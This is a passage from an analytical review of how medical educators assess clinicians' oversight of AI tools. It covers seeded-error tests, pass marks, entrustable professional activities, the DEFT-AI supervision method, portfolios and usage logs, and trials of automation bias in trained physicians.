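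The students had also written their own notes first, whereas doctors who use a scribe usually start from its draft. The exercise therefore tested whether students could improve their own notes, which is easier than finding what is missing from a draft they did not write. It had no pass rate for using AI, because passing depended on history-taking and examination, and students only had to submit a note.

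*A Performance-Based Rubric for Generative AI Use in Medical Students' Research Tasks* reports a pilot with stronger evidence on marking. In spring 2025, 50 third-year students each submitted a research proposal, a transcript of their conversation with an LLM, and a statement explaining how they had used it. Three educators scored every submission from 0 to 3 in each of four areas.

| Area | Average score (of 3) | Students who scored 0 | Agreement between markers |
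|---|---|---|---|
| Documenting AI use | 0.67 | 64% | 0.99 |
| Writing prompts | 1.33 | Not reported | 0.84 |
| Verifying output | 0.41 | 60% | 0.93 |
| Integrating output | 1.64 | Not reported | 0.83 |

The agreement figures are intraclass correlations for the average of three markers. A school with only one marker should expect lower agreement, roughly 0.82 for verification and 0.62 for integration by the standard formula. Scores in the four areas were only weakly related, so students who wrote good prompts did not necessarily verify the results, and a combined score could hide this. The task was research, not patient care, and students who checked a reference without mentioning it may have lost marks for verification. Even so, the verification scores are low enough to suggest that few students check an LLM's output unless told to.

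Educators have proposed exercises closer to clinical work. *AI literacy in undergraduate medical education* describes a station in which an AI recommendation conflicts with the patient's history or examination. The student must accept, question or override the recommendation and justify the choice. Gong and colleagues propose stations on an AI misdiagnosis that leads to a dispute with a patient and on AI-written notes that do not match the facts. Their scoring scale gives 20 points for finding bias or other limits in the AI's data, 30 for ethical judgement and 50 for communicating with the patient.

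This weighting would make the station a poor test of oversight, because a student could miss every flaw in the data and still score 80 out of 100 by explaining the AI's limitations pleasantly and citing the right privacy law. None of the three criteria directly covers whether the student's final decision was right. In the proposed stations, the AI is wrong or conflicts with the clinical picture, so an examination would also need stations in which the AI is right. Gong and colleagues report no pilot results and set no pass mark.

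*Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education* focuses on the process of checking. Students split an LLM's answer into separate claims, decide where and how thoroughly to check each one, weigh the evidence, and then decide what to do with the claim. An examiner can observe each step and give useful feedback, even when the student reaches the right answer by luck. The rubric is meant for coaching. In an examination, a student who followed every step could score well despite harming the patient, so examiners would need to score the decision as well.

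Cost limits how many cases these exercises can include, but LLMs might make it possible to include more. In the Spanish experiment with family doctors, Cusacovich and colleagues replaced actors with a voice-based simulator. It used fixed symptoms and examination findings, answered only the questions the doctor asked, and rejected requests for tests unavailable in primary care. This makes it much easier to give every candidate a dozen consultations, although examiners would have to check that the simulator followed its script.

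### Scoring a test with seeded errors

Examiners can measure both over-reliance and under-reliance by including wrong AI answers in a test. Suppose a clinician works through 40 cases, each with two possible answers, and the AI gives the wrong answer in ten. If the clinician accepts four of the ten wrong answers and rejects three of the 30 right ones, their over-reliance rate is 40% and their under-reliance rate is 10%. They answer 33 of the 40 cases correctly, six where the AI is wrong and 27 where it is right.

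| Candidate | Wrong answers accepted (of 10) | Right answers rejected (of 30) | Score (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician above | 4 | 3 | 33 |
| Accepts everything | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Catches every error but is suspicious | 0 | 7 | 33 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 30 | 10 |

Someone who accepts everything without reading it scores 30 out of 40 (75%), a comfortable pass in many examinations, but catches no errors. The suspicious candidate gets the same score as the first clinician but has the opposite weakness and needs different training. Examiners should therefore report separately how often candidates catch the AI's errors and how often they accept its correct output.

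They should also compare each candidate with the AI alone. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* points out that researchers often do not check how well the AI would do on a task by itself, and that it does well on many tasks. In this example the AI scores 30 alone, so the first clinician adds a net three correct answers, improving the outcome in six cases and worsening it in three. Tossing a coin in those nine cases would do at least that well about a quarter of the time.

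Chance also affects the rates. The clinician accepted four of ten wrong answers, but the exact 95% confidence interval for their true rate over many similar cases runs from about 12% to 74%. They could be a careful clinician who had a bad day or someone who accepts most wrong answers from the AI. Even a clinician who catches all ten errors could have a true over-reliance rate of up to 31%. Examiners can learn almost nothing about an individual from a short station with one or two errors.

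More cases would narrow the confidence interval. If the clinician accepted 40 of 100 wrong answers, it would run from about 30% to 50%. If the AI is wrong in a quarter of cases, presenting 100 wrong answers would take 400 cases. At 30 seconds each, a radiologist could read 400 mammograms in a little over three hours. Written diagnostic cases like those in the GPT-4 trial by Goh and colleagues take about ten minutes each, so 400 would take almost 67 hours. Certifying an individual this way may be realistic for some imaging tools, but not for an LLM that answers general medical questions.

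Shorter tests remain useful for studying groups, because results can be pooled across participants. For example, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), a trial registered in Lahore, planned to give doctors six cases. For one of its two groups, three of the cases would contain deliberate errors. Shorter tests are also useful for teaching, since a clinician can learn from a single missed error without an estimate of their long-term miss rate.

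### Realistic error rates and suspicious candidates

Examiners make the AI's output wrong in a quarter or half of the test cases so that there are enough errors to count. Few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong this often, so clinicians who do well in the test may not do well at work.

Suppose the first clinician in the table keeps the same two rates with a tool that is wrong in 5% of cases. In 1,000 cases, the tool gives 50 wrong answers and 950 right ones. The clinician accepts 20 of the wrong answers and rejects 95 of the right ones, making 115 mistakes. Someone who accepts every answer makes 50 mistakes. The clinician who did better in the test now does much worse, because the tool gives far more right answers that can be wrongly rejected. With these rates, the clinician improves on the tool's accuracy only if the tool is wrong in more than about one case in seven.

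Counting mistakes equally may be unfair to the clinician. At the 5% error rate, they prevent 30 errors but make 95 unnecessary rejections, or about three for each error they catch. That is worthwhile if the errors are missed cancers and the rejections only lead to a second look, but not if the rejections delay urgent treatment. Examiners should decide how much each kind of mistake matters before they set the pass mark, and the answer will differ between tools.

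However, the clinician's rates would probably not stay the same. People who know they are taking a test look for errors, and the wording of the task can prompt them to. At Imperial, students had to say whether each GPT-3.5 answer was correct. Averaged across questions, 71% of those who responded recognised a wrong answer, but only 57% accepted a right one. This pattern would be expected if the students suspected a trap, but there are other possible explanations. The questions may have differed in difficulty, and the share of students responding fell from 98% to 59% during the session.

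Examiners can make a trap less obvious by asking for an ordinary clinical decision, such as whether to order a scan, instead of asking whether the AI is right. They can also vary the number of errors, giving some candidates none, so that candidates cannot work out how many are left to find. It seems fair to tell candidates that the AI may be wrong, as it may be in practice, but not how often. The errors should also resemble those the tool really makes. An absurd drug dose is easy to plant but also easy to catch, so it would show little about whether a doctor notices a missing contraceptive pill.

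Questionnaires, examinations and simulated cases do not reproduce the experience of using a tool that is wrong once in a hundred cases. A candidate would have to read about 1,000 cases to encounter ten errors at that rate. A test in which the tool is often wrong measures whether clinicians can find errors when they are looking for them, but finding out whether they look on an ordinary shift requires observing them at work.

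### Setting a pass mark

The pilots described here have not set a pass level for overseeing AI, which is the last of Tsuei's four steps. Examiners have established methods for doing this in other subjects. In the Angoff method, each judge estimates the chance that a barely competent candidate would handle each case correctly and adds up the estimates. The average of the judges' totals becomes the pass mark. In an OSCE, examiners often give each candidate an overall judgement as well as a checklist score, then calculate which checklist score corresponds to an overall judgement of "borderline".

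Both methods require examiners to have a realistic idea of competent performance, which they may lack when AI is involved. Examiners would probably expect a good radiologist to catch most of an AI tool's errors. But even the very experienced radiologists tested by Dratsch and colleagues got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A pass mark of 80% on such cases would probably fail many experts, while one based on the experts' actual scores would let through readers who get about half of the cases wrong.

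It would be better to base the pass mark on what patients need. If a tool is safe only when clinicians catch eight of every ten errors, the pass mark should be set at that level, even if hardly anyone reaches it. A high failure rate would then be useful, because the hospital would learn that human checking is not enough to make the tool safe and that it needs a second reader or a better tool.

The pass mark should also set separate limits on how many wrong answers a candidate accepts and how many right answers they reject. With a single total, a candidate who accepts everything might pass because their score on the right answers makes up for their errors on the wrong ones. A candidate who rejects everything would pass if the only limit were on over-reliance.

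Short tests will misjudge some clinicians. If candidates must catch at least eight of ten errors, a clinician who normally catches 60% of errors has about a 17% chance of passing by luck, and one who normally catches 90% has a 7% chance of failing. Resits make lucky passes more likely. With three attempts, each using new cases, the weaker clinician has a 42% chance of passing at least once. Examiners can reduce both kinds of mistake by giving candidates near the pass mark more cases and combining all the results, instead of starting again.

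Some schools automatically fail candidates for a single dangerous act. If accepting a lethal dose from an AI tool counted as one, a clinician who catches 90% of such errors would fail one time in ten when tested on a single error. It is safer to respond to a missed lethal dose with more testing and supervised practice, and to keep the clinician from using the tool alone until these are complete.

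Any pass mark also goes out of date. Tsuei asks whether educators should review competencies at fixed intervals or after specific events. For a test tied to one tool, a major software update seems the natural time for a review. Tests for clinicians who supervise AI agents are even less developed. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a 2026 review found no validated test for individuals that covers setting an agent's permissions, recovering from its errors and independently checking its work.

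## How is competence judged at work and recorded in portfolios?

The only way to tell whether clinicians still check AI output at the end of a long clinic is to assess their ordinary work. Medical educators try to do this through workplace-based assessment, in which supervisors watch trainees care for patients, discuss cases with them or read their notes, and record a judgment each time.

A single observation is weak evidence, because a resident may correct an AI scribe's draft carefully only while the consultant is in the room. Training programmes therefore collect many observations before they decide how far to trust a resident.

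### From single observations to trust

Since 2005, educators have organised these decisions around entrustable professional activities (EPAs), units of clinical work that a supervisor lets a trainee do under a stated level of supervision. *Development of entrustable professional activities for family medicine in South Africa* describes a five-level scale. The table applies it to an invented EPA, reviewing and signing notes that an ambient scribe has drafted.

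| Level | Where the supervisor is | What the resident does with AI-drafted notes |
|---|---|---|
| Observe only | Doing the work | Watches the supervisor correct a draft |
| Direct supervision | Next to the resident | Corrects the draft while the supervisor watches |
| Indirect supervision | In the building | Corrects drafts alone, and the supervisor reads each one before it enters the record |
| Distant supervision | Available off-site | Signs notes, and the supervisor checks a sample later |
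| Supervising others | Not needed | Signs notes and supervises juniors who do the same |

Supervisors make small decisions of this kind all day. A consultant might let a resident sign the afternoon's notes alone because the patients have simple problems and the clinic is running late. *"Languaging" tacit judgment in formal postgraduate assessment* (2020) calls this ad hoc entrustment. It covers one task on one occasion and sets no precedent. In summative entrustment, a committee decides that the resident may do the activity from now on at a given level of supervision. According to *Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace*, this decision resembles a licence to practise limited to one EPA, and the committee should base it on many pieces of evidence.

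Ad hoc decisions to trust a trainee are a shaky basis for the larger decision because they depend on more than the trainee's ability. Supervisors have different gut feelings about the same trainee, and they also weigh the risk to the patient and the urgency of the task. Gilchrist, Hatala and Gingerich (2021) point out in *A collective case study of supervision and competence judgments* that a recorded level of supervision may therefore not reflect the trainee's competence. If the consultant in the busy clinic enters "distant supervision" in the resident's record, the committee may take it as a sign of skill when the actual reason was a staffing problem.

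Even so, trust and skill are related. In *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students' Clinical Skills Performance* (2020), supervisors most often trusted students to work under indirect supervision when they rated the students' skills as competent or nearly so. The link was clearest for activities that students practised often, such as taking a history. Few supervisors have watched many trainees oversee an AI tool, so their trust is probably a poorer guide to skill in that task.

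There is also no agreed point at which a trainee should be given more independence. *Ward rounds in internal medicine* (2018) tested a checklist for observing ward rounds. It reports that there is no gold standard for when to entrust a task to a trainee, and no clear threshold on the checklist between the five levels of supervision.

### EPAs for AI-assisted work

*Reimagining Core Entrustable Professional Activities for Undergraduate Medical Education* (2023) was an early attempt to add AI to the 13 core EPAs that the AAMC expects of new US residents. One proposed addition is "proficient use of health care technologies", which covers electronic records, telemedicine and AI diagnostic tools. That is too broad to entrust, because a student might handle records well but still accept every wrong suggestion from an imaging program. In one example, students use AI to confirm their diagnoses. This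 is a risky habit to teach because a student and a program can make the same mistake.

A narrower EPA would name the task, the kind of tool and the patients. *AI In Dental Education* sensibly adds that trainees should take on AI-related tasks only after showing they can do the work without AI. Assessors would then look at what the trainee adds to the tool's output, such as examination findings or the patient's wishes.

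Other proposals apply entrustment to the tool itself. In *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues suggest judging an AI tool on three qualities that supervisors look for in trainees: ability, integrity (transparency and honesty) and benevolence (alignment with ethical principles). They focus on educational tasks, such as screening applications to medical school, but a hospital could similarly check how often an AI scribe leaves out a medicine and whether it marks passages where the recording was unclear. Benevolence is the hardest of the three to apply because software has no intentions, so a hospital would have to judge the choices of the company that makes it.

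Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* why the decision to trust a person and the decision to trust a tool must stay separate. A trainee learns from a supervisor's corrections and is accountable for the outcome, whereas an AI tool does not learn from those corrections, is not accountable, and can get worse without warning after an update. Their six-level scale ranks educational uses of AI by how much harm an unreviewed error would do, and they leave decisions about the learner to existing competency frameworks.

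In practice, a single permission reflects both decisions. A hospital might let a resident sign AI scribe notes under distant supervision for routine visits in English, but require closer supervision for visits with an interpreter, where scribes have copied the interpreter's errors into the note. The closer supervision is needed because the tool is less reliable in those visits and its mistakes are harder for the resident to catch, not because the resident has become less competent.

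### Supervising a learner who uses AI: DEFT-AI

A supervisor who sees only a finished note or a correct diagnosis cannot tell how much of the work the trainee did. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025) address this in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Their method, DEFT-AI, is a structured conversation whose name stands for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation on the use of AI.

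In an invented example, a resident admits a 79-year-old man who has been confused for two days and has a positive urine dipstick. The resident has asked an LLM which antibiotic to give an older man with a urinary infection, and plans to prescribe the one it named.

The conversation starts with *diagnosis*, which covers the learner's own reasoning and how they used the tool. The supervisor asks, "What did you think was wrong before you opened the app, and what exactly did you type?" The resident had already assumed an infection and asked only about treatment, so the LLM's answer was not a second opinion on the diagnosis.

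Under *evidence*, the supervisor asks what supports the diagnosis, what counts against it and how the resident checked the output. The resident says the man has no fever and no pain when urinating, and admits not having opened the guideline the LLM cited. According to *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, a summary of the method, the supervisor can also ask about the tool's limitations, or have the learner present a case without AI to see how well they reason alone.

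During *feedback*, the resident speaks first and says, "I more or less asked it to agree with me." In *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, Hill suggests asking where the learner and the AI disagreed and which was right. In this case they didn't disagree, because the resident's question to the AI already assumed the diagnosis.

*Teaching* addresses the gaps found so far. The supervisor explains that many older people have bacteria in their urine without being ill, so the dipstick is weak evidence for the cause of the confusion. They then describe the patient to the LLM again, this time listing his medicines and leaving out any diagnosis. The new answer includes a bladder drug he started last week, and a drug reference confirms that it can cause confusion.

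The supervisor ends with a *recommendation*: "Keep using it to widen your list of causes, but for the next month show me the question and the answer before you prescribe." In *Foundations of AI in Clinical Education*, Chang and Day (2025) describe this step as deciding whether the learner should keep using AI in such cases, and whether supervision should be direct or indirect. This is an ad hoc entrustment decision, and a written record of it could go into the resident's portfolio.

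Abdulnour and colleagues also distinguish two ways of working with AI. A "centaur" delegates well-defined tasks to the AI and keeps the critical decisions, while a "cyborg" goes back and forth with the AI at every step. They recommend the centaur approach when a case is risky or uncertain. The resident instead delegated the most important decision to the AI.

DEFT-AI has spread quickly among teachers. The University of California, San Francisco, offers a teaching resource on it, *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI*, and the American Academy of Allergy, Asthma and Immunology includes it in a handout, *Teaching Fellows About AI* (2026). The handout lists only the first four steps and omits the recommendation, so the conversation is still good teaching but no longer ends in a decision about how much to trust the learner.

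The method takes time, and supervisors can ask only about AI use they know of. Hill warns that when supervisors do not use AI openly, residents use it "badly — and privately". Many supervisors also feel unqualified. According to *Bridging the Implementation Gap in Medical AI Education*, most clinicians trained before AI and report limited confidence in evaluating reasoning that involves it. They can still ask good questions, since the supervisor in the example needed to know about confusion in older people but hardly anything about LLMs.

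In *When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict* (2026), Heslin offers an alternative called SEED (surface, explore, evaluate, decide). It is meant to stop supervisors from automatically siding with either the learner or the AI tool when the two disagree. It would not have helped with the confused patient, because the resident and the LLM agreed. A supervisor who starts a discussion only after a disagreement will miss errors that the learner and the tool share.

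### What a portfolio could contain

A portfolio is a record of work, feedback and reflection that lets others judge competence over time. For AI oversight, it could include six kinds of entry.

| Entry | What to record | Main weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Observed case | What the trainee did with the AI output, and how much supervision they needed | The trainee knew that somebody was watching |
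| Annotated override | First opinion, AI output, decision, reason and later outcome | Leaves out errors the trainee never noticed |
| Audit of scribe notes | Draft, signed note and recording of the visit | Slow, and needs the recording |
| Fault report | What the tool did, in which version, and the reply | Depends on how often the tool fails |
| Course certificate | Subject, date and any test result | Says nothing about behaviour at work |
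| Reflection | What the trainee would do differently | An LLM may have written it |

The last weakness is that polished writing may now reflect the model's abilities as well as the learner's, as Patil and colleagues note. They would have learners disclose the tool and submit evidence of their reasoning, and would keep direct observation and oral examinations for skills that a doctor must be able to perform unaided.

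Trainees also tend to choose their best cases for their portfolios. A portfolio of 20 correct overrides could come from a resident who checks the AI's output carefully, or from one who distrusts all of it and was right in those 20 cases. A fairer portfolio would require an equal number of cases in which the trainee changed a decision because the AI was right. It would also include some cases the trainee did not choose, such as AI scribe notes picked at random by a supervisor.

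The NHS Fellowship in Clinical AI, a UK programme for clinicians, already uses a portfolio. Fellows spend two days a week for a year in a team that develops, deploys or evaluates AI tools. The first cohort had eleven fellows, according to a 2023 evaluation of the programme, which has since advertised for a fifth cohort. Deng, Ruta and colleagues (2024) set out the requirements in the fellowship's *Clinical AI Curriculum*. Each fellow writes a personal development plan and meets a supervisor for at least an hour a week. The supervisor gives written feedback at an induction meeting, a midpoint review and a final appraisal. The portfolio holds a record of learning, reflections, certificates, awards, posters, publications, presentations and computer code.

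The portfolio is good evidence that a fellow can help to run an AI project. One project, for example, tested a program for reading lymph node samples on more than 1,000 digitised slides. The portfolio is weaker evidence that a fellow can oversee AI tools in everyday work, because a fellow could fill it with code and publications and include no case in which they caught a tool's mistake or accepted one. The curriculum covers automation bias, but its listed contents suit the expert users who evaluate tools for a hospital better than the doctors who use them on a ward.

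### How much evidence is enough?

In the NHS fellowship, the portfolio has to show progress towards the goals in the fellow's own development plan. That is reasonable, since projects vary so much. In the Royal College of Pathologists' *Gaining skills in a fellowship in clinical artificial intelligence in histopathology*, a histopathology fellow explains that the curriculum may sound open-ended because it has to fit every project. But two fellows can complete the fellowship without having shown the same abilities, so completing it does not show that a fellow has met a common standard of competence.

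In the South African programme, a committee reads the trainee's portfolio and sets a level of supervision for each EPA. One of the programme's principles is saturation, meaning that the portfolio has enough entries for a decision. In interview research, saturation is the point at which further interviews add nothing new, so for a committee it would be the point at which another entry is unlikely to change its decision.

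When errors are rare, an auditor has to check many notes before further checks add little new information. If a resident leaves a serious error in one in ten signed notes, an auditor who checks ten randomly chosen notes has a 35% chance of finding no serious errors. With 30 notes, the chance falls to 4%. At ten minutes per note, checking 30 notes takes five hours, so a programme with 20 residents would need 100 hours for one round of audits of one tool.

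In *Use of entrustable professional activities for reliable overall entrustment decisions*, Schumacher, Sklansky and colleagues (2026) calculated how many EPAs a committee needs to judge to make a reliable overall decision about a resident. They analysed 166,077 supervision levels that committees at 48 US paediatric programmes had assigned to 4,250 residents across 17 EPAs. Six EPAs gave a reliability of 0.8 and twelve gave 0.9, where 1 is perfect. At graduation, 9 to 13 were needed for 0.9.

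By the standard formula, a single EPA would have a reliability of about 0.4. A resident's level on one activity is therefore only a rough guide to their level on others, and a committee should be wary of assuming that a resident who works well with an imaging program can also supervise an AI scribe. Consistent scores can also be wrong, for instance if a committee likes a resident and rates all their work a little too high.

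Research on medical portfolios in general has similar findings. Judges who work alone often agree only moderately about a portfolio, and they agree more when they share criteria and can discuss their ratings. Trainees and supervisors commonly complain about the time portfolios take. None of this research, including the paediatric study, concerned AI oversight. Agreement may be worse there because judges have less experience of what good work looks like. Patil and colleagues note that educators have no agreed instruments for certifying that a learner can use AI safely.

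### What certificates and usage logs prove

Doctors who have finished training seldom keep a portfolio on AI and are more likely to have certificates from continuing education courses. In 2026, the AMA introduced its Ethical AI Use in Medicine Series, case-based education meant to help physicians "evaluate, implement and oversee AI". Working through cases is better preparation than listening to a lecture, but education credits normally reflect hours of study, sometimes with a short quiz at the end. A credit shows that a doctor completed the course and perhaps that they could recognise a good answer at the time.

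Usage logs cover ordinary shifts and cost little to collect, and doctors can't choose which cases they include. A hospital can see when a doctor opened a draft, what they changed and when they signed it. *Leveraging AI to Accelerate Competency-Based Education in the Health Professions* describes using AI to audit health records and give trainees feedback on their work.

Logs are better at showing that a doctor was careless than that a doctor was careful. A doctor who signs a two-page note four seconds after opening it has not read it, but one who signs after four minutes may have read every line or been doing something else. A portfolio entry can supply the reasoning that the log lacks, and the log can show whether the careful cases in the portfolio are typical. A hospital needs both to judge a doctor fairly, even if the doctor holds a certificate.

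### Are override rates fair?

The rate at which a clinician overrides a tool's advice is the easiest figure to extract from a log, but it is also easy to misuse. Heslin notes that clinicians dismiss a large share of computer alerts, often because of alert fatigue or because the advice does not seem relevant to the patient. Disagreement does not show that the clinician or the tool was wrong. The tool may lack information that the clinician has, or it may be set to a different level of risk than the clinician would accept.

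The right dismissal rate also depends on where someone works. In the earlier example of one tool used on a general ward and in a unit with very sick patients, a nurse who judged every alarm correctly would dismiss 84% of them on the ward and 31% in the unit. A manager who compared the two figures might wrongly conclude that the ward nurse was ignoring alarms and needed training.

A hospital could try to count only overrides that turned out to be wrong, but it often learns whether the doctor was right in only some cases. For example, suppose a lung nodule program marks 100 spots. A doctor orders CT scans for 40, of which ten prove to be nodules, and dismisses 60, of which three are nodules. The scans reveal the 30 false alarms within weeks, but the three missed nodules may come to light years later or never. Until then, the doctor's record shows 30 unnecessary scans and no misses, so they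 seem too trusting of the program, although they dismissed three of the 13 real nodules. Doctors who knew that the hospital was counting could improve their figures by dismissing more marks.

Comparing decisions with an expert consensus, as Raka and colleagues propose for scribe drafts, is fairer than using a raw override rate if the experts judge each case without seeing the AI output or the trainee's decision, since wrong advice misleads experts too. Reviewers should also look at a random sample of accepted and rejected advice. They will still disagree in many cases, and then they can fairly judge only whether the clinician considered the relevant facts and gave a sound reason. Raw override rates are more useful for prompting a conversation. If a doctor's rate doubles in a month, somebody should find out whether the doctor, the patients or the software has changed.

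### The privacy cost of logging

Logs of conversations with an LLM reveal more than logs of alerts, because they can contain details about patients and they show what the clinician did not know. *Generative AI in psychiatric education* proposes that supervisors periodically review learners' logs and that programmes audit AI use across whole year groups. This would catch leading questions like the one about the antibiotic. But a resident who expects the consultant to read every question may stop asking basic ones, or ask them on a personal phone, where the hospital can't see the advice or protect the patient's data.

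*Promise, Mimicry, and Surveillance* recommends that, before institutions acquire an AI teaching tool, they document what data it collects, who will receive the data and how long they will keep the data before deleting them. For logs of clinical AI, it would also help if supervisors used most logs only for feedback and told trainees in advance which small sample will count towards a decision about them.

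Written reflections carry a similar risk. The UK's General Medical Council does not ask doctors for their reflective notes when it investigates a concern, but a court can order a doctor to disclose them. A trainee who has signed a note with a dangerous error therefore has a reason to leave the error out of their portfolio, although a reflection on it may be the most useful entry they could write.

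These audits also intrude on patients' privacy. An auditor can find out what an AI scribe left out only by listening to the consultation, so the hospital has to keep a recording that it might otherwise delete. It could limit the intrusion by selecting a few visits at random, keeping only those recordings and deleting them after the audit. The resident should not know which visits were selected until they have signed the notes.

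## Does training make clinicians' use of AI safer?

Educators, employers and regulators who call for AI training mostly assume that it will protect patients. To test that assumption, a study must measure an outcome that matters to patients and compare clinicians who took the training with similar clinicians who did not. Much of the research on AI training lacks one or both of these elements.

Educators often rank the outcomes of a course with a scheme that the researcher Donald Kirkpatrick devised in the 1950s. The lowest level is whether participants liked the course. The next three are what they learned, whether they behave differently at work, and what changes as a result. In medicine, that last level ultimately means whether fewer patients come to harm. For AI oversight, it helps to split learning into knowledge and performance, as Miller's pyramid does.

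### Satisfaction and confidence

Evaluations often measure only outcomes at the bottom of this scale. In July 2025, Cai and colleagues tried out one module of their training programme on 28 medical students, who spent a day with four instructors learning about medical uses of AI through lectures, hands-on sessions, group presentations and discussion. Afterwards, 15 students filled in an anonymous questionnaire. On ratings from 1 to 5, their satisfaction averaged 4.0 and their confidence 3.63, while three measures of engagement averaged between 3.8 and 4.05.

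If the 13 students who did not reply had rated their satisfaction at 3, the class average would have been about 3.5. The students rated their confidence only after the workshop, so their score of 3.63 could be a rise, a fall or no change. The questionnaire did not test whether they could judge an AI tool's output. Cai and colleagues rightly present the workshop as a test of feasibility and advise caution about the results. The study is reasonable evidence that students will attend such a workshop and mostly enjoy it.

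AI can raise confidence without improving ability, so confidence is an unreliable outcome measure. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students who had not yet started their main clinical rotations. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing examination. One group had no help, another read correct AI-generated explanations, and the third read explanations that were plausible but wrong. The figures in the table come from a news report, Solan's *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students* (2026).

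| Explanation | Correct answers | Average confidence (3-point scale) | Share of errors that matched the misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 1.42 | 25% |
| Correct | 23% | 1.90 | 30% |
| Misleading | 9% | 1.92 | 70% |

Both kinds of explanation raised students' confidence by about the same amount. Students given misleading explanations were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. A course that measured success by confidence could therefore record a gain while its students became more confident in wrong answers.

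The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Guessing among five options would give 20%, so the students without help may have been doing little more than guessing. Students who read misleading explanations chose the promoted option in about 64% of all their answers (70% of the 91% they got wrong), yet students who read correct explanations chose the right option in only 23%. If students had simply deferred to the AI, the correct explanations would have helped a lot. Teng and colleagues conclude that falsehoods harm this group more than correct guidance helps it, but the contrast may partly reflect how they wrote the explanations, since the misleading ones perhaps pointed more clearly to one option.

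In *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) compare this trial with a more encouraging study by Xin and colleagues, which followed 372 senior students who used AI tools under supervision during 12 months of clinical rotations. Students who engaged more with the tools later reported higher AI literacy, which predicted higher scores for critical thinking. Ong and colleagues suggest that supervision may explain why one study found benefits and the other harm.

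That is possible, but Xin's students were also more senior, and they rated themselves, whereas Teng's students had their answers marked. Since AI can raise confidence regardless of accuracy, some of the improvement Xin's students reported may also reflect greater confidence.

### What the Lahore trials measured

Two trials led from Lahore, Pakistan, measured performance instead, but neither tested the effect of training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025, randomised 60 licensed physicians, of whom 58 finished. They had 75 minutes to work through up to six written cases. Both groups could use conventional resources, and one could also use GPT-4o. Graders scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

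*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that physicians with GPT-4o averaged 71.4% and those without it averaged 42.6%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. But the physicians did better than the AI in 31% of cases, according to LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers led the trial. These cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the AI seems to have missed.

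All the physicians had taken 20 hours of training, including how to recognise the AI's mistakes. The trial's registration, listed in Veeva's *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among medical doctors*, required participants to have at least ten hours of instruction. The 27.5 points therefore measure the effect of giving GPT-4o to trained physicians. No group had GPT-4o without the training, so the trial cannot show how much the training contributed.

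The US trial by Goh and colleagues, in which physicians gained almost nothing from GPT-4 and few had much experience with it, is a weak substitute for the missing group. Physicians who had an LLM scored about the same in both trials, 76% in the United States and 71% in Pakistan. The scores differed much more among physicians without one, at 74% and 43%. This suggests that the Pakistani physicians' larger gain was mostly due to having more room to improve, though the comparison is loose because the American figures are medians, the Pakistani ones are averages, and the cases and marking may have differed. GPT-4o, the model used in Pakistan, was also newer.

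The second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how trained physicians perform when some of the AI's advice is wrong. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan took part. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

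| | Error-free advice (22 physicians) | Errors in three of six cases (22 physicians) | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors didn't affect physicians' scores in those three, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the other three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that consulting ChatGPT was optional and that about 70% of participants in each group did so.

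The trial is good evidence that wrong AI advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. It does not show whether the training helped, because untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points or more. It also had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether physicians given partly wrong advice did worse than they would have done without AI.

Neither trial tested whether clinicians need training in critical evaluation as well as access to AI. LUMS takes the GPT-4o trial to suggest that they do, which may well be true.

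### Closer tests of teaching

Some studies come closer to testing the effect of teaching. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave second-year medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then a diagnostic case in a web application with a built-in chatbot. The 185 students in the sample ranked the possible diagnoses before and after using the chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26, or more than a quarter of those whose accuracy changed.

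Students whose accuracy rose or fell said the chatbot had influenced them more than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. They could tell that it had changed their minds but apparently not whether the change was for the better, even though they had just heard a lecture on AI's limits. Because every student attended the lecture, the exercise measured the effect of the chatbot, not of the teaching. The weakest students improved most, but some of them would probably have done better on a second attempt anyway.

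Warning users that AI makes mistakes is about the most minimal form of training. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* describes a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which standard warnings made no meaningful difference to how medical students diagnosed cases after feedback labelled as ChatGPT's. The students already gave this feedback less weight than people usually give to advice, and Kıyak and colleagues suggest that further warnings hardly matter once a source has little credibility. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether warnings help clinicians who trust a tool too much, the group they are meant for.

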